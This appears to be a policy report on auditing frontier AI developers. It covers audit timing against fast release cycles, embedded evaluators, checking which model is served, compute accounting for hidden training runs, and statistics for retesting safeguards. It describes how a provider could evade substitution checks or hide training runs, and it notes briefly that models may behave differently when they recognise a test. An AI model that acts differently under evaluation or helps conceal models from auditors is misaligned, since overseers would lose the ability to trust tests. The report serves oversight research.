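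In May, METR reviewed the section of another Anthropic report on the risk of AI automating research, and again asked for better staff surveys. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) takes account of changes that METR expected Anthropic to make. METR says it will publish a further review if the actual changes differ in ways that affect its opinion. The updated review thus gives an opinion on planned corrections, much as a verifier would on a developer's plan under the FRONTIER Act.

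Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the March review, a right that METR wants to limit to removing confidential information. Published reviews may therefore come from the more cooperative companies, or from times when a company did reasonably well. Compulsory publication would remove this bias. As a smaller improvement that needs no law, METR could begin each review by listing its previous recommendations to the company and what became of each one.

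## Why the pace of AI development strains an audit timetable

METR may have had to repeat some of its advice to Anthropic simply because a more capable model arrived between the two reviews. Any regulator that audits frontier developers on a timetable will face the same problem. OpenAI's main releases in 2026 give a sense of the scale of the problem.

| OpenAI model | Release in 2026 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | April |
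| GPT-5.6 | Summer, after the government asked in June for a staggered release |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October, then held back |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November |

The table leaves out smaller models and anything OpenAI released before April, so the full count is probably higher. An auditor who visited on 1 December 2025 and again a year later would have found at least four new models, three of which already had a successor. If audits were six-monthly, three releases would have fallen between those on 1 June and 1 December 2026.

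Illinois has chosen yearly audits. The FRONTIER Act would require an assessment of the largest developers at least every six months, and Anthropic has proposed a law that would require risk reports at the same interval, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

The four releases came about ten weeks apart on average. At OpenAI's 2026 rate, about 26 models would appear in the roughly five years that British regulators took to assess the EPR reactor design. The reactors should run for about 60 years, so the assessment time was equal to about a twelfth of their working life, while a twelfth of the ten weeks between models is less than six days.

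### When a correction arrives in time

Suppose a developer releases a model and replaces it *r* weeks later. Auditors start work on the day of release and finish after *a* weeks. The developer then needs *f* weeks to carry out their recommendations and show that the corrections work. The developer can finish this before replacing the model only if *a* + *f* is less than *r*.

| Case | *a* | *f* | *r* | Corrections ready | Time left before replacement |
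|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week audit | 6 | 4 | 8 | Week 10 | None (two weeks late) |
| Three-week audit | 3 | 4 | 8 | Week 7 | One week |
| Six-week audit, started four weeks before release | 6 | 4 | 8 | Week 6 | Two weeks |
| Three-week audit, faster releases | 3 | 4 | 5 | Week 7 | None (two weeks late) |

Halving the audit satisfies the condition, but customers still use the faulty model for seven weeks and the corrected model for one week. Starting early works slightly better in this example, and the auditors keep their full six weeks. If they started ten weeks early, every correction could be in place on release day, provided the version they examined was close enough to the final one. This is a strong argument for staged audits over a single audit at release.

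The condition is a simplification. Some customers keep using an old model after its successor appears, so a late correction can still protect them. Follow-up time also varies widely. OpenAI fixed the two weaknesses that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent within one business day, while a recommendation to rebuild a data centre's access controls could take months.

A regulator can also use the same numbers to work out how many auditors it needs. If one team does both the audit and the follow-up, it has ten weeks of work for each model, but a new model comes out every eight weeks. The team falls two weeks further behind with each release, and starts auditing the fifth model on the day the sixth comes out.

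Six weeks is also short for an audit. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit takes from several weeks to a few months. An AAL-2 audit, in which auditors rely mainly on evidence they have gathered themselves, takes months. A three-month audit would miss an eight-week deadline even if the developer fixed every problem on the day it received the report.

Money is probably not the main obstacle. With a release every eight weeks, auditing every release at AAL-1 would cost roughly $2 million to $4 million a year. Brundage and colleagues estimate that continuous access at the two highest assurance levels would cost several million dollars a year. Neither level was feasible when they wrote, so for now fast releases push regulators towards shallow audits.

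### What outlasts a model

Many audit findings concern the company rather than a particular model, so they stay true after a new model is released, until the company changes what they describe.

| Finding | After a new model arrives |
|---|---|
| Ordinary accounts can copy checkpoints | Still true until the developer removes the access |
| The risk committee meets only after managers have decided on a release | Still true until the company changes its procedure |
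| Nobody on the night shift can stop a training run | Still true, and more serious if the model is more capable |
| The model solved 86 of 226 cyberattack challenges | Auditors must repeat the test |
| The filters miss 2% of dangerous requests | Auditors must repeat the test, even if the filters are the same |

In effect, each finding has its own *r*. A ten-week correction to a storage system is well worth making if the company will use the system for three years, but ten weeks spent correcting one model's test results may be wasted.

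Auditors can use this when they write recommendations. "Fix this jailbreak" applies to one set of safeguards, whereas "Before each release, try every jailbreak found in the previous model" applies to all later models too. However, a developer can follow a good procedure and still release a dangerous model, so auditors need to recommend both specific fixes and procedures.

Durable findings also need rechecking when capabilities jump. Security that was adequate against criminals may be too weak once a model is valuable enough for a foreign intelligence service to target. Staffing can also fall behind. Ten people who can properly review the code that AI agents write in March may be too few in September if the agents are then writing three times as much.

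### AI that speeds up AI research

In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that models had gone in four years from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

Faster programming shortens the time between models, but only the part spent on programming. Suppose a developer spends four weeks of an eight-week interval on programming and the other four on training runs, human trials and decisions. If AI makes the programming ten times faster, the interval falls to 4.4 weeks. It cannot fall below four unless AI also speeds up the other work, for example by choosing better experiments so that researchers need fewer. If the developer needs four weeks to follow up on the audit's recommendations, a 4.4-week interval leaves about three days for the audit itself.

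The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors. Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, argues that this might become possible as early as the summer of 2027, and that progress might then be between two and 20 times as fast as now. At five times today's speed, eight weeks' worth of progress would take about 11 days. Wiblin is campaigning for tighter rules and the range is very wide, but a regulator designing a timetable now should at least have a plan for progress at twice the current speed. ARI regards automated research as the capability most likely to make development too fast for any fixed cycle for reviewing standards.

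Releases may not speed up this much. A developer could keep releasing a model every ten weeks and put more progress into each, because customers need time to adapt and safety tests take time. The condition would then look easier to meet than it is. Staff might have used and replaced several internal models between releases, and each public model would differ more from the one the auditors knew. For risks inside the company, the better measure of *r* is the time between successive models that staff use. Developers do not routinely publish that figure.

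California may ask developers to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. A state report recommended this in November 2026, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). Auditors could treat a sharp rise in that computing power as a warning that their timetable would soon be too slow.

### Separate schedules and automated monitoring

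An obvious response is to examine different things at different intervals. Brundage and colleagues propose a mixed timetable in which auditors would examine slow-changing matters such as governance only once or twice a year, releases would prompt reviews, and monitoring software would alert the auditors when the system moved outside agreed limits.

Reviewing slow-changing matters yearly, and models when they are released, saves a lot of work because auditors need not interview the board again whenever a model changes. But the reviews prompted by releases still have to meet the same deadline as before. Matters expected to change slowly can also change suddenly, for instance if a company dissolves its safety team the week after its yearly review. Someone also has to combine the results of the separate reviews, a job Brundage and colleagues give to a lead auditor.

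A review also can't start until the auditor learns of the event. California now allows developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, which is more than a quarter of the life of a model replaced after eight weeks. The November report recommends a 48-hour limit.

Automated monitoring works best for faults that someone has already thought of. A program can check every hour that a filter is switched on and still miss a new kind of misbehaviour that the filter was never built to catch. Even collecting a random sample of a model's conversations for people to read has limits. It "doesn't let you anticipate new problems before they happen", Jacob Steinhardt, who leads the non-profit AI lab Transluce, told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

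People also need to act on alerts promptly, which did not happen when OpenAI's monitor issued an alert in September. If the limits are too tight, frequent harmless updates will trigger so many alerts that auditors start to ignore them. Brundage and colleagues note that developers may update AI systems far more often than companies in other regulated industries update their products.

### Inspectors inside the company

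Auditors who work at the company all year can save time on each audit because they already know the staff and systems and can start auditing a model months before its release. In his September order, Newsom asked experts to consider this arrangement.

The report that followed calls for independent testing and verification at every stage of training, development and deployment, according to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). Wiblin reports that state-licensed evaluators would have full access to the people and information they needed, and that the state would see their unredacted findings. These are recommendations to the legislature and not yet law.

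Some developers have already voluntarily given outside evaluators access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive employee-level access. The six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk teams, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic cannot block their reports. It can ask them to remove certain kinds of information, such as customer data and model architecture details, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

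OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements don't give them the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised.

"Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," said Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects the six-person team to spend most of its capacity just keeping up with internal documents, a problem he has seen in security audits of large organisations.

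Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none. He thinks auditors mainly need access to people, who can presumably point them to the documents that matter. He also argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team, because it can't audit a role it doesn't understand. By that standard, few audit teams are large enough. ARI expects government examiners to run short of time before expertise, because the number of developers, products and stages to examine will keep growing.

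Inspectors who stay at a company also form friendships there. Chiodo worries about auditors who get a desk and a badge and go to the company's Friday drinks, and the legal scholar Lilian Edwards calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* reports that Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are already under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs. The article also reports that Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote California's law on registering auditors, hears the same from evaluators who want companies to let them back in.

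Business ties can add to the problem. Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, although the two companies already ran a joint business group, according to the Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

Banking regulators have long placed examiners inside the largest banks, and both Anthropic and ARI use them as a model. Bank examiners rotate, which makes capture less likely, but each new inspector has to learn the company, so rotation loses some of the time that embedding saves. As a compromise, a regulator could replace a third of the team each year. California's report also recommends that the state consider assigning evaluations itself, which would help with commercial pressure but not with the social ties that form between inspectors and company staff.

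Finding a weakness is also not enough if nobody makes the company correct it, as the failure of Silicon Valley Bank showed. Embedding inspectors shortens *a* but has much less effect on *f* unless their recommendations come with deadlines and consequences.

### AI tools for auditors

If AI makes developers faster, it can make auditors faster too. An AI tool can read every transcript from a training run overnight, compare two versions of a safety framework, or repeat last month's attacks on a new model. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to automate their procedures wherever they can, partly so that others can repeat them. They expect automation to reduce costs, although auditors may spend the savings on more computing power as the risks grow.

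Auditors must also retest their tools with each new model, because a tool that detects one model's known misbehaviour may miss different misbehaviour in the next. This retesting takes up some of the time the tools save. The most capable tool may also be a model made by the company under audit, or even the model under audit, which creates a conflict of interest. Using a competitor's model would avoid the most obvious conflict, but the developer would have to agree to give that model access to confidential information.

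AI tools also speed up the audit more than the follow-up. Suppose they cut a six-week audit to one week, while follow-up still takes four. If releases come every eight weeks, the corrections now arrive in week 5, three weeks before the next release. But if releases come every four weeks, the corrections arrive no earlier than the next release, even if the audit takes no time. Developers can use AI to write software fixes faster, but not to speed up hiring a night shift, installing new hardware or persuading a board to change its mind in the same way. For a developer that releases often, the slowest of these corrections will limit the timetable however good the auditors' tools become.

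### Slowing development to fit the audit

The remaining option is to lengthen *r*. A regulator could forbid a developer to release its next model until auditors had verified the serious corrections from the last one. In the example above, with a six-week audit and four weeks of follow-up, releases would be at least ten weeks apart instead of eight. The developer would release about five models a year instead of six or seven, and would have a strong reason to finish its corrections early.

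A two-week delay per model is modest for one company, but it matters more if competitors outside the regulator's reach don't face it. The auditors would also need deadlines, as they would for checks during training.

On 12 September Amodei called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI backed the idea, according to TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*. Amodei proposed that embedded evaluators verify the slowdown. That would give more work to auditors who are already struggling to keep up, and Krywko notes that no standard yet exists for what a rigorous audit involves. Chiodo called Amodei's view of what auditors would have to do "extremely naive".

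The federal government already delays some releases. According to ARI, the Trump administration regularly prevents releases based on criteria it has not specified. Such delays give auditors more time only by accident, and developers can't plan corrections around them.

Delaying releases also does not by itself slow development inside the company, so the gap between what the public has and what staff use would grow. California's report goes further and recommends giving the state power to cap recursive self-improvement. As Wiblin describes it, the state could limit the share of a company's computing power used by AI systems doing AI research. A court could also make proof of compliance a condition of further model development. The cap depends on a definition of AI research that companies can't avoid by relabelling the work. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra welcomed the report but did not mention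 the cap among the parts he named.

Lawmaking is slow too. The California legislature returns on 7 December 2026, but by default a law passed in 2027 would not take effect until January 2028. At its 2026 pace, OpenAI would release five or six more models before then. The law could take effect sooner in two ways. Legislators could make it effective on signature, which requires a two-thirds vote in each house, or pass it by a simple majority in a special session, in which case it would take effect about three months after the session ends.

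## Why claims about AI systems are hard to verify

Even with plenty of time, an auditor would struggle to confirm much of what a developer says about its models. For example, before relying on a developer's claim to have fixed a dangerous fault, the auditor has to establish that the tests covered the model customers use and resemble real use, that the company has no undisclosed model with the same fault, and that the fix covers more than the one example in the audit report.

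### Is the audited model the one in use?

The simplest check compares the digital fingerprint of the file the auditors tested with that of the file on the company's servers. If the fingerprints match, the files are almost certainly identical. But this checks only a stored file, and a company could keep the approved file on a server while using a different one to serve customers.

Honest companies can also fail the fingerprint check. Developers often compress a model before release by storing its weights less precisely (quantisation). This completely changes the fingerprint but usually has little effect on the model's behaviour, so the auditor has to test the compressed version as well. The auditor also can't detect configuration drift from a fingerprint of the weights, because the filters and prompts are in other files.

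An auditor can instead send the same prompts to a reference copy of the model and to the service that customers use, then compare the answers. Most research on this method concerns companies that host open-weight models, because anyone can obtain a reference copy. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites an earlier finding that a third of the tested services offering Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models, did not match the published weights.

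*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tests several ways of catching a provider that secretly substitutes a cheaper model.

| Method | What the researchers found | How a provider could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Classify the writing style | About 50% accuracy on compressed models, no better than guessing | Use a compressed copy |
| Ask the model what it is | It often names its family, but reports its size or compression correctly less than 5% of the time | Instruct it to give another name |
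| Compare benchmark scores | One 70-billion-parameter model scored 78.2% before compression and 77.8% after | Send recognised test questions to the genuine model |
| Test whether two sets of answers differ statistically | No better than chance when a compressed model gave 20% of the answers | Mix the two models |
| Compare the probabilities the model gives each word | The strongest software method, sensitive even to compression | Withhold the probabilities |

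Later methods are harder to evade. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a test that asks natural questions, each only once, so a provider has trouble recognising the audit. *One Token Is Enough* relies on language models being bad at choosing at random. Each model picks different numbers more often than others, for example, so many one-word answers together can help identify it. Even so, *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) describes methods based only on a model's output as having limited robustness against realistic substitution.

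Unlike a customer, an auditor working inside a frontier developer can ask for the model's word probabilities and a reference copy of the model. The auditor should also send some of its prompts through ordinary customer accounts that the company doesn't know belong to it. Otherwise the company could send the auditor's requests to the approved model and everyone else's to a different one.

Hardware attestation deals with the problem more directly. The model runs in a sealed part of the chip, which produces a signed record of the software and weights loaded there. Cai and colleagues measured the slowdown using a small model on one chip. Text output per second fell by about 15% when the chip handled one request at a time, but by less than 3% when it handled 64 at once, which is closer to commercial use. A frontier model runs on many chips, so its slowdown could be different. The auditor also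 has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and the record covers only servers where the developer has installed the system.

### Are there models or training runs the auditor was not shown?

An auditor cannot fingerprint a model it does not know exists. The main way to look for undeclared models is compute accounting, which compares all the computing a company's chips could have done with the jobs the company has declared. If the declared jobs account for nearly all of that capacity, too little remains for a large secret training run.

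*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) gives a formula for the number of chip-hours a declared job accounts for. The auditor divides the number of operations in the job by the number a chip actually performs in an hour, which is the chip's theoretical hourly maximum multiplied by the share of that maximum the job achieved.

Suppose a developer runs 100,000 chips for 30 days, or 72 million chip-hours. Each chip can perform at most 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour. The developer declares one training run of 10²⁶ operations and says its chips ran at 40% of their maximum speed. At that speed, the declared run would use 69.4 million chip-hours. The remaining 2.6 million would be enough for a hidden run of about 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations, which is well below the thresholds in current laws.

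But if the chips actually worked at 50% of their maximum, the declared run took only 55.6 million chip-hours. The other 16.4 million could have been used for another run of about 3 × 10²⁵ operations, three times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. A developer hiding a run therefore has a reason to understate its efficiency, and the auditor should assume high efficiency unless it can measure the real figure.

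*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) says frontier developers probably track computing power meticulously because it is so expensive, and that the main difficulty is sorting it by use. But the company writes those records itself. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), chip activity alone is a poor check on them, because training and other AI work use the same basic arithmetic. An auditor can repeat parts of some declared jobs to confirm the reports, and can limit the connections between groups of chips so that they cannot work together on a large run. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes that secure processors issue a receipt for each job, which would let a company account for its full capacity without revealing what the jobs contained.

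Another approach does not require trusting the company's chips. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, propose putting a power meter on the electricity supply. During training, the chips all compute at the same time and then exchange results, repeating this cycle about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls fairly regularly. Answering customers' requests does not normally produce this pattern.

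In simulations, the method detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. An auditor who judged each five-minute period separately would get about three false alarms a day, so Kimpson and colleagues also combined readings over a day, which reduced the rate to 0.1%. Of eight ways to hide training, only greatly varying the amount of work between exchanges was effective, and the method still caught at least 87% of those runs over a day. In small-scale training, this also took 93% to 267% more computing power to reach the same result.

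These are good results for a cheap device, but nobody has yet tested the method on a real data centre. Other computing work with a similar rhythm can trigger a false detection. A frontier developer trains models legitimately for much of the year, so detecting training does not show whether the run is the one the developer declared.

Compute accounting also covers only the chips the auditor knows about. A developer could rent more from another company, so the auditor should look at invoices and interview staff. Brundage and colleagues suggest paying rewards to employees who report unexplained computing, at least for the most demanding audits. Small jobs are harder to detect. Retraining a finished model to remove its safeguards takes a small fraction of the computing needed to build it, and would fit easily into the 2.6 million unexplained chip-hours in the example. If the accounts don't balance,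 the company may be hiding something or may just keep poor records.

### Does a test result describe behaviour outside the test?

Auditors can test only a tiny share of the situations in which a model will be used. A model with ten optional tools can run with 1,024 combinations of them, before anyone varies the task or the language. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, who finds it "very difficult to make sure that these results actually tell us much" beyond the settings tested. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that results become more variable as testers move from a single model to a whole system and then to several agents working together.

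Auditors can improve coverage by replaying real tasks, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done with requests from their own staff. This works best for ordinary use and reveals less about tools the company has not launched or criminals who are not yet customers.

The result also depends on how hard the testers try. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of completing a cyberattack on each attempt. Testers who try ten times have an 18% chance of seeing it succeed, while an attacker who tries 200 times has a 98% chance. Better supporting software can widen the gap further, as it did for Astra's scores on puzzle games.

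A single success proves that a model can do something, but repeated failure shows only that the testers could not get it to with the time and tools they had. An auditor who reports that a model lacks a dangerous ability should state how many attempts were made, what software the testers used, and whether they removed the safeguards or retrained the model first. Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test or, in experiments Krywko describes, when they believe they are talking to an AI company's employee. Good behaviour in a test is therefore weaker evidence than it seems.

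### Did the correction remove the fault or only the reported example?

Suppose a filter lets through one dangerous request in 1,000, and the developer says it has fixed the problem. An auditor sends 500 dangerous requests, and the filter blocks them all. Even if the developer had changed nothing, this would happen about 61% of the time (0.999^500 ≈ 0.606).

The table shows how the evidence improves with more retests.

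| Retests, all clean | Chance of this result if the filter still fails once in 1,000 | Failure rate the auditor can rule out with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 1 in 34 or higher |
| 500 | 61% | 1 in 167 or higher |
| 1,000 | 37% | 1 in 334 or higher |
| 3,000 | 5% | 1 in 1,000 or higher |

An auditor retesting a filter that blocks dangerous requests needs about 3,000 retests without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. Even then, if the filter received a million dangerous requests a year, it could still let through almost 1,000 of them.

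The auditor should choose the number of retest attempts in advance. Otherwise, an auditor who sees one request get through may be tempted to keep testing until the average looks acceptable. Allowing for one failure at the same confidence requires about 4,700 attempts.

These figures assume that the attempts are independent and represent the requests the filter will face. Auditors can easily break the first assumption by generating thousands of prompts from a few templates. If a program writes 100 versions of each of 30 templates, and all the versions of a template succeed or fail together, the 3,000 attempts give only as much evidence as 30 independent ones. With 30 clean results, the auditor can rule out only failure rates of about 9.5% or higher.

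The second assumption fails against a determined attacker. A failure rate of one in 1,000 could mean that every dangerous request has a small chance of getting through, or that one wording in 1,000 works every time. The two look the same in a random sample of wordings. But an attacker learns from each refusal rather than choosing wordings at random, and once they find one that works, they can use it repeatedly and share it.

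Auditors therefore need both a large random sample and skilled people to attack the corrected system. They can report how much effort the attack took, for example that four experts with full knowledge of the old fault failed to find a way through in 200 hours. This is useful evidence, but nobody knows how to convert it into a failure rate.

The choice of requests matters as much as the number. If the developer trained the filter to detect the request in the audit report, sending that request 3,000 times will confirm only that the filter detects it. If the original attack worked by splitting a forbidden question across several messages, the auditor should split many other forbidden questions in different ways and keep the new versions secret until the retest. The auditor should also repeat some older tests, because retraining a model to correct one fault can cause another.

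### Why a weld is easier to check

An engineer who repairs a cracked weld can scan its whole length with ultrasound or X-rays to check whether the crack is gone and measure any remaining flaw. Inspectors do miss flaws. For example, the excess carbon in the Flamanville reactor vessel was discovered only after EDF had installed the vessel. But inspectors know roughly what kinds of flaw to look for, and where.

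Physical tests also reveal more about untested cases than tests of AI systems do. If a steel beam safely carries ten tonnes at its centre, it will carry nine tonnes in the same place. Engineers can calculate the stress from a heavier load and then add a safety margin. A language model, by contrast, may refuse a dangerous request in English and answer it in another language, and no accepted theory predicts which small changes will matter.

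Unlike a beam, an AI system also faces thousands of people looking for a small change in input that would make it fail. Engineers design some buildings to withstand sabotage, but a saboteur usually has to be there in person, whereas anyone with an account can attack an AI system from home.

### Four levels of assurance

The four AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues proposed in January 2026 differ mainly in the auditors' access and in how far the auditors trust the company. The figures for their costs are rough estimates.

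| Level | Main access | Duration and cost | Can detect | Can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | Queries to several versions of one system, with filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and obvious gaps between policy and documents | Abilities that are hard to draw out, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment |
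| AAL-2 (moderate) | Some access to the model's internal workings, samples of logs, computing records and interviews across the company | Months; $1 million or more | Careless practice and selective reporting of favourable results | Problems outside the sample, hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 (high) | Full access to all models, training data and relevant internal messages | Several years; several million dollars a year | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs if compute accounting is good enough | Tampering with the monitoring systems, collusion, compromised chips |
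| AAL-4 (very high) | Tamper-evident records, attested hardware and inspections at short notice | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | New methods of evasion and unknown flaws in cryptography |

At AAL-1, an auditor might conclude that three weeks of tests found no evidence that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. From AAL-2, auditors check that customers are using the audited model. At AAL-3, an auditor could state that the company had carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size. Anyone who reads only that a company "passed an audit" will not know which of these things the auditor checked.

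Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. That seems sensible for most purposes, but a law that limits the size of training runs would need something close to AAL-3, because auditors at the lower levels can't establish that a company has no hidden runs.

### The readiness forecasts in December 2026

Brundage and colleagues judged that AAL-1 could be achieved immediately and expected AAL-2 to be ready by early to mid-2026, given investment in standard methods and protection for trade secrets. They were uncertain about the higher levels, but thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if significant investment began soon.

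The forecast for AAL-2 was slightly early. METR's access at Anthropic since October exceeds the AAL-2 requirements in some respects. But the standard methods are not yet available, and no company or auditor appears to have published an audit graded on this scale.

A full AAL-3 audit in early 2027 now looks unlikely. AAL-3 auditors should be able to examine any part of the company, and someone other than the company should pay them. METR has broad access at Anthropic, but Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that staff may not share customer data, legally privileged information or details of the models' architecture with METR's team. OpenAI's arrangement with Apollo Research is narrower. According to Mowshowitz, six people will work at OpenAI for four months with access to selected models and checkpoints.

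Reaching AAL-4 in late 2027 looks optimistic, since the power-meter research published in October 2026 used only simulated data. AI tools could speed up the software work considerably, but someone would still have to install meters and attested chips across many data centres, and companies would have to agree to surprise inspections.

### Giving auditors access without giving away secrets

Developers have good reasons to be careful about giving outsiders access. In February 2023 Meta gave approved outside researchers an early version of Llama, and the full model, weights included, then appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) cites this as an example of accidental exposure. Brundage and colleagues note that thieves have taken research secrets from at least two frontier developers.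 An auditor that works for several companies could also unintentionally carry one company's methods to another.

Hurel and colleagues consulted 39 experts, in a project supported by Google, and rated the risks of different kinds of access to AI models. Letting someone read a model's weights carries a high risk of theft, and letting them change the weights carries a high risk of sabotage, because they could insert a hidden fault that affects every later user. Ordinary queries also carry some risk, since a competitor can train a copy on enough of a model's answers. The ratings are indicative, and some of the risks are still theoretical.

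Many of the precautions are familiar from other industries. The developer can screen auditors, log their sessions, and give them passwords that expire when the audit ends. Contracts can require auditors to delete data and report any breach. The most sensitive material can stay in a clean room.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues that having auditors work at the company's offices allows stronger physical security than giving them remote access. However, auditors there may overhear secrets unrelated to their work. Companies can reduce that risk by seating auditors away from other projects and making them wait before joining a competitor.

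Auditors also need to keep their test questions secret, because a developer that sees them can train its model to answer them. A secure enclave, a sealed computing environment similar to the one used for hardware attestation, can hold both the auditor's questions and the developer's model without either side seeing the other's material. OpenMined, which makes software for this purpose, has tested the approach with Anthropic and Britain's AISI, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

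An auditor can sometimes manage with less sensitive access. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small AI programs to carry out three kinds of audit, varying what each program could see, how many queries it could make and how large it was.

- To estimate whether a model treated two groups differently, more queries and a larger auditing program helped more than seeing inside the model.
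- To detect a developer that had swapped a model's real answer for its answer to a different question, seeing inside was decisive.
- To detect lies by a language model, the first layer of internal access gave most of the benefit. With kinds of lie the program had not seen in training, more access did not always help.

A developer that refuses to reveal a model's internal workings could therefore offer more queries for some audits, but this would be a poor substitute when the auditor suspects the company of doctoring the answers. The first two experiments used very small models, so regulators should not use them to calculate exactly how many extra queries would make up for missing internal access. Goyal and colleagues also point out that the outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in could not query the main model involved.

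Confidentiality can also weaken an audit after the auditors have seen the evidence. Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo may not publish information from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The confirmation rule protects OpenAI from rumours but also gives it some control over the evidence. The legal scholar Lilian Edwards told Krywko that redactions will be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". A government official with security clearance could read the full report and check whether each redaction was necessary.
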